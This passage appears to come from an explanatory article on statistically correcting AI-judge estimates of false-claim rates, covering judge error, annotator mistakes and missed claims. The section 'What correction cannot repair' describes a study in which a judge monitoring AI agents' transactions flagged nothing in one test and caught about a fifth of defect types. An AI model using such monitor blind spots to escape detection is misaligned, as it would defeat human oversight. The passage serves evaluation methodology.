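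The interval is wider than the earlier margin of 2.9 points because it allows for a correlation of 0.2 between claims from the same answer. The report should also give the judge's exact version and instructions, since changing either can change the error rates. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favorable result.

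### What correction cannot repair

No formula can recover the true rate from the output of a judge that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions, and in one test it flagged nothing. PPI++ would still give a valid estimate with such a judge, but only because it would fall back on the human labels. Elsewhere, the judge caught about a fifth of the types of defect. If it caught the same share of individual defects, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on its false alarm rate. The study presents this range as a rough illustration, because the share was measured on types of defect rather than single conversation turns. Error rates for single claims can't correct a rate for whole answers either, because the units again don't match.

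Both methods assume the human labels are correct. Suppose 20% of Model A's claims are false, and annotators miss 30% of those but make no other mistakes. They will label 14% of its claims false. With enough labels, both methods will then give estimates near 14%, with narrow intervals around that wrong rate. More labels from the same annotators won't fix this, so the annotators need testing too, for example by mixing in claims already known to be true or false without telling them which ones.

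Finally, the correction applies only to claims that reached the judge. Suppose an extractor finds 100 claims, of which 20 are false, but misses another 20, of which 10 are false. The corrected rate will be 20%, while the true rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. To find out how many claims the extractor misses, people have to read some complete answers and list the claims themselves.
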